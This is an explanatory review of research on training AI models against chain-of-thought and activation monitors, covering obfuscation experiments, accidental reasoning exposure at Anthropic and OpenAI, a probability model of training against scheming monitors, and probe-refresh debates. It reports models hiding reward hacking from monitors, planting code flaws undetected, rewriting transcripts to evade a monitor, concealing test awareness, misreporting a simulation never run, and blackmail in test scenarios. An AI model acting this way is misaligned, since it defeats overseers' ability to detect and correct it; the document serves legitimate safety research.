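A penalty would do more damage if its effects spread beyond the tasks used in training. In 2026, researchers tested whether this happens in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice tasks that contained leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The prompt told the model to ignore the leak, but training rewarded answers that followed it and penalised reasoning that revealed the model had done so.

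The researchers trained the model on three of the four tasks and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each task in turn and using four random seeds. They also tested the models on conversations in which a user held a dangerous medical belief, a subject that never appeared in training. In the clearest runs, models kept following the leak on the unfamiliar tasks while a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened when the penalty applied only to a summary written after the reasoning.

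These runs show that obfuscation can generalise, but they don't establish how often, since the researchers chose the clearest of four runs for their graphs. When they removed the special tags that had marked the leaked information in training and put the leak in ordinary prose, obfuscation under the reasoning penalty carried over to only two of the four held-out tasks in the larger model. None of the tasks required written reasoning, so the results may not apply to harder kinds of misbehaviour.

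### Rewarding informative reasoning

A penalty need not lead to obfuscation if another part of the reward discourages it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult maths problems with a scoring flaw that rewarded any negative number as much as the correct answer. When the reward also included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning, the model kept exploiting the flaw while its reasoning looked genuine to the monitor.

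The team then added a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the answer. For each problem the model writes 16 chains of thought, $z_1$ to $z_{16}$, each with an answer. The score for an answer $y$ that followed reasoning $z$ is

$$\log\pi(y\mid z)-\log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(y\mid z_k)\right)$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average across all 16 chains, the score is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If the answer is equally likely after any of them, the reasoning says nothing specific about it and the score is 0. (In training, the team also divides by the length of the answer and caps the reward.)

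With this addition, the model cheated less and its reasoning became more transparent, even though the reward still included the monitor's verdict. The method needs no labels that identify cheating. It kept the model's reasoning roughly as easy to monitor as a method that used true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict. On the easiest-route view, the added reward raises $\kappa$, the extra loss from hiding.

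The method has no guarantee of success, because reasoning can be informative about an answer without being informative about whether the answer is a cheat. If $c$ records whether it is, the information that the reasoning carries about the answer divides into two parts:

$$I(y;z)=I(c;z)+I(y;z\mid c)$$

Training can raise the total by raising only the right-hand part, which does not help a monitor detect cheating. In the experiments, though, monitors were generally more accurate when the total was higher. Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning could become obfuscated without any pressure on it, so removing the monitor from the reward does not always prevent obfuscation.

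### What developers have disclosed

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card, or public safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a technical error that had exposed the reasoning to the code that computes rewards. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Separately, filters that could read the reasoning had helped select some of the fine-tuning data.

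*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier exposures. One, in Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities. The other, near the end of Opus 4.6's training, was an error that affected less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood argues that someone inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance of missing it is $0.92^{100}$, about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

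Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not make the model worse at maths, which suggests that the text had no hidden function in that domain. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The exposure alone is unlikely to explain the higher rate, because Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training.

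Mythos Preview's reasoning also remained useful for catching some misbehaviour. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test of whether models would continue an attempt to compromise research. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its output, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. A monitor that read only the output would have missed the mismatch.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, automated graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI tracked a monitorability score from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, and it stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on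 the score. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning, usually for more samples than in the training of any released model, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had raised. Some of the remaining concern is that training suppressed rare statements. Suppose the model revealed a harmful goal in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to affect an average score, but in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

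According to a news summary from the brokerage Webull, Anthropic estimated that reasoning also leaked into rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it aims to bring this below 0.1%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a test of how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Mythos 5.1 did better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1's reasoning is harder to monitor.

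None of these measurements isolates the effect of the accidents. Redwood Research suspects that the accidents matter less than ordinary training on answers. Its researchers think Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and suggest this is partly because Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer. If Redwood is right, most of the change came through the spillover seen in the output-supervision experiments, and fixing the reward code would not prevent it.

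### What applies to activations

Probes on activations share some of these problems. The lie-detector experiments showed that a model trained with a probe in its reward can still misbehave in ways that the probe misses. Training on text alone can also change what a probe reads, as it seems to have done in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study.

The comparison is weaker when a model can conceal something by not writing it. A model that can carry out a plan without writing about it can omit the plan from its text and perform just as well, but some of its activations must still contain the information it needs to act. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* provides direct evidence, since linear probes on the activations during the reasoning still caught most of the cheating after training had defeated the text monitor. Those probes played no part in the reward, so the result provides little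 evidence about how well they would work after training against them.

Activations have also revealed thoughts that Claude models left unwritten. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-testing transcripts without writing this down. An early version of Mythos 5.1 described the results of a simulation it had never run. Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's activations at that point into words, and the output included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

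Another difference is that gradients can pass from a probe through the activations it reads, but not from a text monitor through the words it reads. Experiments on written reasoning are therefore a better guide to probes used as rewards than to probes included in the loss.

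## Whether internals can be used in training and still serve as a test

Suppose a monitor catches a nearly finished model scheming, that is, pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The monitor may be a probe, or another model that reads the model's written reasoning. The developer can train on the flagged cases to remove the behaviour, or keep the monitor out of training so that it remains a test. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* models this choice with a few probabilities.

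### A selection model

The post sorts the models that a training process might produce into three groups. A model is aligned with probability $A$, a schemer that the monitor can detect with probability $D$, and a schemer that it cannot detect with probability $U$. In the simplest version, training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers and does nothing else. The chance of an undetectable schemer then becomes

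$$U'=\frac{U}{A+U}$$

With $A=0.5$, $D=0.4$ and $U=0.1$, training raises the chance of an aligned model to 0.83 and the chance of an undetectable schemer to 0.17. Both rise because the 0.4 assigned to $D$ is divided between them. The post focuses mainly on catastrophe, so it gives more weight to the increased chance of an undetectable schemer and concludes that, on these assumptions, developers should almost never train against such a monitor.

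Training might also teach the model something more general. The post measures this with a coefficient $R$, which compares the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training with the ratio before:

$$R=\frac{A'/U'}{A/U}$$

In the example the ratio starts at 5, so training changes it to $5R$:

| $R$ | Aligned | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
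| 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Training lowers the chance of an undetectable schemer only if $R$ is greater than $1+D/A$, which is 1.8 here. At $R=1.8$, every detectable schemer has become aligned, so exceeding 1.8 would require training to also align some schemers that the monitor cannot catch. Even $R=1$ requires five out of six detectable schemers to become aligned.

The threshold rises with the share of models that the monitor flags. If $D$ were 0.8 and both $A$ and $U$ were 0.1, $R$ would have to exceed 9. A developer could estimate $D$ by running the monitor on several versions of a model, such as rejected release candidates. According to the post, more flagged examples might make training more effective if they all come from one version. But if many versions scheme, some will probably learn to evade the monitor.

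A commenter pointed out that restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming has the same effect as the simple filter, provided the runs are independent. A developer who keeps restarting until a model passes therefore also has a 0.17 chance of ending up with an undetectable schemer. For this developer, training against the monitor is better than restarting if $R$ exceeds 1. The higher threshold applies to a developer who would stop after finding a schemer, or use it only under close supervision. In MacDermott's example, where every misaligned model learns to pass the test, $R$ is 0.1, so restarting is much better.

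The post also gives reasons to depart from the formula. Even if $R$ is high, a developer may want to keep some detectable schemers to show others the danger, or to estimate how often future models will scheme undetectably. A developer who must soon hand over critical work to an AI may accept a low $R$, because even a detectable schemer would then be catastrophic.

### Estimating $R$

The post suggests estimating $R$ by building several monitors that seem to fail independently, training against some and testing with the others. It concedes that the result might not hold in unmeasured situations, and that the framework replaces one intuitive judgement with another, namely "how well will this generalise?"

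One commenter doubted that developers have enough independent monitors to make even this estimate. The commenter also worried that a company has reasons to announce that it has fixed a problem, and that training against the most obvious detector removes the easiest way to prove the company wrong. In reply, someone defended training on flagged examples of frequent, individually minor failures, such as deliberately doing poor work. Leaving those failures in place is also a problem, since developers want to use the model for safety research.

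Another commenter noted that researchers cannot build an undetectable schemer to practise on, because any schemer they can recognise is detectable by definition. In practice, the boundary between detectable and undetectable schemers is blurred and depends on how hard researchers look. A model may also move from one group to the other. If it has to pass through a detectable stage before it becomes good at hiding, training against the monitor at that stage could make it undetectable.

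Experiments with planted misbehaviour suggest that $R$ varies widely. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie undetected when the lie detector was weak and became mostly honest when it was strong.

### Frozen and refreshed probes

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda is more worried about probes that researchers keep retraining, say every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. A model can evade a frozen probe by moving the information slightly, and a newly trained probe will probably still find it. Repeated retraining penalises the information wherever it moves, so Nanda expects it to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all. He thinks developers would be tempted to retrain the probe anyway, because doing so would probably make the training more effective.

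A commenter objected that Nanda was running together different outcomes of training against a probe:

- The model changes its behaviour without shifting its representations.
- The model shifts its representations, but a new probe can still read them.
- The model shifts its representations into a form that a new probe cannot read, such as a nonlinear form when the probe is linear.

Nanda is willing to risk an unreadable shift when he trains against a frozen probe. The commenter saw no reason to think this risk is higher for a model that has already shifted in a readable way. If anything, the commenter argued, such a model will probably shift readably again, so refreshing the probe carries about the same risk as before. Nanda replied that refreshing the probe repeatedly would eventually destroy the ability to probe, because it puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

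Some invented numbers show what each of them gets right. Suppose each round of training has a 30% chance of fixing the behaviour, a 68% chance of a readable shift and a 2% chance of an unreadable one. A developer who stops after one round will probably still have a misbehaving model, but a new probe can usually expose it. A developer who refreshes the probe and continues until one of the other outcomes occurs has a

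$$\frac{0.02}{0.30+0.02}\approx 6\%$$

chance of an unreadable shift and a 94% chance of a real fix. If the chance of a real fix in each round is only 2%, the chance of ending with an unreadable shift is 50%. A readable shift doesn't foretell an unreadable one, but repeated rounds give the unreadable one more chances to occur. The danger is greatest where honest behaviour is hard to learn. This calculation also assumes that the odds stay the same from round to round, whereas Nanda's reply implies that they get worse.

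The existing evidence fits the view that whether a network compensates depends on whether its task requires the feature. Fel and colleagues' toy network needed a forbidden feature for its task, and it learned to encode that feature nonlinearly when the feature was frequently deleted during training. Harmfulness stayed readable in the internals of language models that gained nothing from harmful answers.

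The commenter also proposed refreshing the probe without rewarding readable shifts, by letting the gradient flow through the probe's construction. Suppose the activations average $\mu$ on dishonest answers and zero on honest ones, and the probe's direction is the difference, $v=\mu$. Ordinary refreshing treats $v$ as a constant during each update. If $\mu$ turns from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the score $v\cdot\mu$ falls from 1 to 0 and stays there until the next refresh. If $v$ changes along with $\mu$, the score is $\mu\cdot\mu$, which equals 1 at both points. The model can then lower the score only by bringing the two averages closer together, not by turning the activations.

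The commenter expected this to reduce readable shifts and hoped, with less confidence, that it would also reduce unreadable ones. The algebra supports the first effect more than the second. The penalty now measures how well this kind of probe can separate honest from dishonest answers, so the model can lower it by losing that separability, which is the property Nanda wants to protect.

### Training with one tool and testing with another

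In Goodfire's February essay, McGrath suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing. The training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and McGrath proposes sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Testing has to be thorough only once, before release, so it can use slower tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. McGrath calls the scheme hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

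For this to work, the test has to catch models that have learned to evade the training tools, and its accuracy on ordinary models can be a misleading guide to whether it will. In the selection example, training leaves a 0.83 chance of an aligned model and a 0.17 chance of a schemer that the training monitor misses. If a second tool catches 90% of those schemers and raises no false alarms, only 2% of the models that pass are schemers. If it catches only 20% because it shares most of the monitor's blind spots, 14% of the models that pass are schemers.

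Tools that rest on the same assumptions are likely to share blind spots. McGrath notes that the most successful tools so far are all based on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different they can be. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can recognise a wider range of representations. That is a reason to test them on models trained against simpler tools, which Nanda lists among the experiments still to be done.

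*Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that language models trained to hide harmless concepts, such as HTML, from probes when a trigger was present also evaded safety probes that researchers fitted afterwards. The models were explicitly trained to evade probes, so the result shows that evasion can generalise, but not that ordinary training against a probe would teach it.

Evidence from text monitors is more encouraging. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant security flaws in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read the model's reasoning, the model used that reasoning to persuade it that the flaw was harmless. The post suggests that a monitor reading only the finished code could still have served as a test, because the model had not been trained against it.

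Developers can spoil a test without training on it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes attempts to stop models blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios suppressed blackmail in the test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Using a different tool is therefore not enough to keep a test valid if the training examples closely resemble the test cases.

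### The case for admitting more proxies

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should consider training against more detectors, because training on ratings of outputs has already produced fairly well-aligned models. Adding a single detector may teach a model to hide bad behavior, but adding several different ones could make hiding it harder than behaving well. For example, after Anthropic trained Sonnet 3.7 against monitors of both its reasoning and its code, reasoning no longer helped the model plant flaws without alerting a monitor.

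The post also cites FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which models trained against deception probes learned to cheat on coding tests, sometimes shifting their activations and sometimes writing justifications for the cheating. Combining strong penalties for being caught and for moving away from the original model produced honest models instead. The post also discusses Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which the monitor could not see the model's actions. Josh Levy, a commenter, argued that this made it easy for the model to hide its intention and still cheat. If the monitor had seen everything, solving the task might have been easier than cheating.

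The opposing argument is that a detector should be held out of training. Byrnes adds an objection about AI systems that keep learning after release. If a fixed judge supplies the reward and training is powerful, the system will learn to fool the judge. If training is too weak for that, it may also be too weak to stop the system from drifting away from good behaviour.

The post accepts much of this and recommends keeping some detectors out of training. It also recommends targeted responses over penalties. For instance, a language model could describe in general terms what went wrong, and the developer could then train the model to reason about a principle that rules it out. The post recommends such training more strongly against careless work and cheating than against scheming, because developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

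Kaufmann and colleagues, whom the post cites, offer a way to choose among proxies before training. They classify a reward on the written reasoning by how it relates to the reward on the answer. If the two conflict, for example because cheating raises the reward on the answer but revealing it in the reasoning is penalised, training makes the reasoning harder to monitor. They predict no such harm if the two rewards are unrelated or support each other. Applied to activations, this approach would favour probes for traits that the task does not reward.

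Developers could also reverse the order Schoen recommends. The post suggests that detectors of short-term processes, such as probes, might be suitable for training if long-term behaviour remains available as a test. But a model may behave well because it recognises the test. FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that without effective lie detection, developers who rely on behavioural evaluations have to trust that models cannot game them. FAR.AI thinks lie detectors could eventually help to train models too, if they withstand the pressure of training, but says "the research is not there yet".

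### What Anthropic does

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it does not train against monitors that read activations. Its two stated exceptions concern only written reasoning. The company also keeps its training monitors, alignment audits and deployment monitors out of the loss and reward, but it acts on what they find, which affects training indirectly.

To limit that influence, the company uses three separate sets of cases. The monitors and audits form the outer test. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy come from a third set. For subtle problems, the company says it waits to intervene until it understands the cause. It has left some behaviour alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not investigated the causes thoroughly enough.

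The same report gives some idea of how well its training monitor might withstand attempts to evade it. The monitor, which reviews reinforcement learning episodes, reliably flagged about 90% of the kinds of cheating that Anthropic tested. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of detected cheating to make them look less suspicious. With one attempt, it never brought a case below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40% of cases. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train against the monitor, but the result is also a good reason not to start training against it.

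Engineering difficulty may not do much to stop developers from changing their policy on using internals in training. A commenter under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda, however, thought that using internals would be so awkward in leading developers' training systems that they would do it only for a large benefit.

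The more a developer's audits rely on internals, the more it would lose by training on them. The best-established use of internals is in deployment, where developers use probes to detect misuse. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), such probes require almost no extra computation because they read activations the model has already computed, and combining them with other classifiers reduces both computation and errors. Nanda described the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards as experimental and "non-load-bearing".

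Anthropic reports a larger supporting role for internals. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it says it does not understand the model's internal states well enough to rule out deception by studying them alone, but it ran most of its important evaluations both normally and with steering vectors that suppressed the model's sense of being tested. When it did the same with Mythos Preview, steering made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse but changed deception and power-seeking little. Anthropic relied on this result as one of two main safeguards against a model that behaves well only in tests. The other, which it trusted more, was evidence from real use inside the company. It had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose such a model.

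Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it does not train against what this monitoring finds. Its audits as a whole can still miss problems. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this behavior, but the deployment monitor did.

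Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* presents the training process and the alignment assessment as separate reasons to think that Anthropic has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. If developers train on the tools they use for the assessment, the two reasons are no longer separate.

By November, one of the headline figures in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 came from readings of the model's internals. According to the system card, an investigator examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores how far the model's recognition of a test shaped its choices. The score reached the reporting threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse,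 or by how much. If Anthropic ever trained against these readings, a lower figure could mean that tests influenced the model less or that the tools had become worse at reading it.
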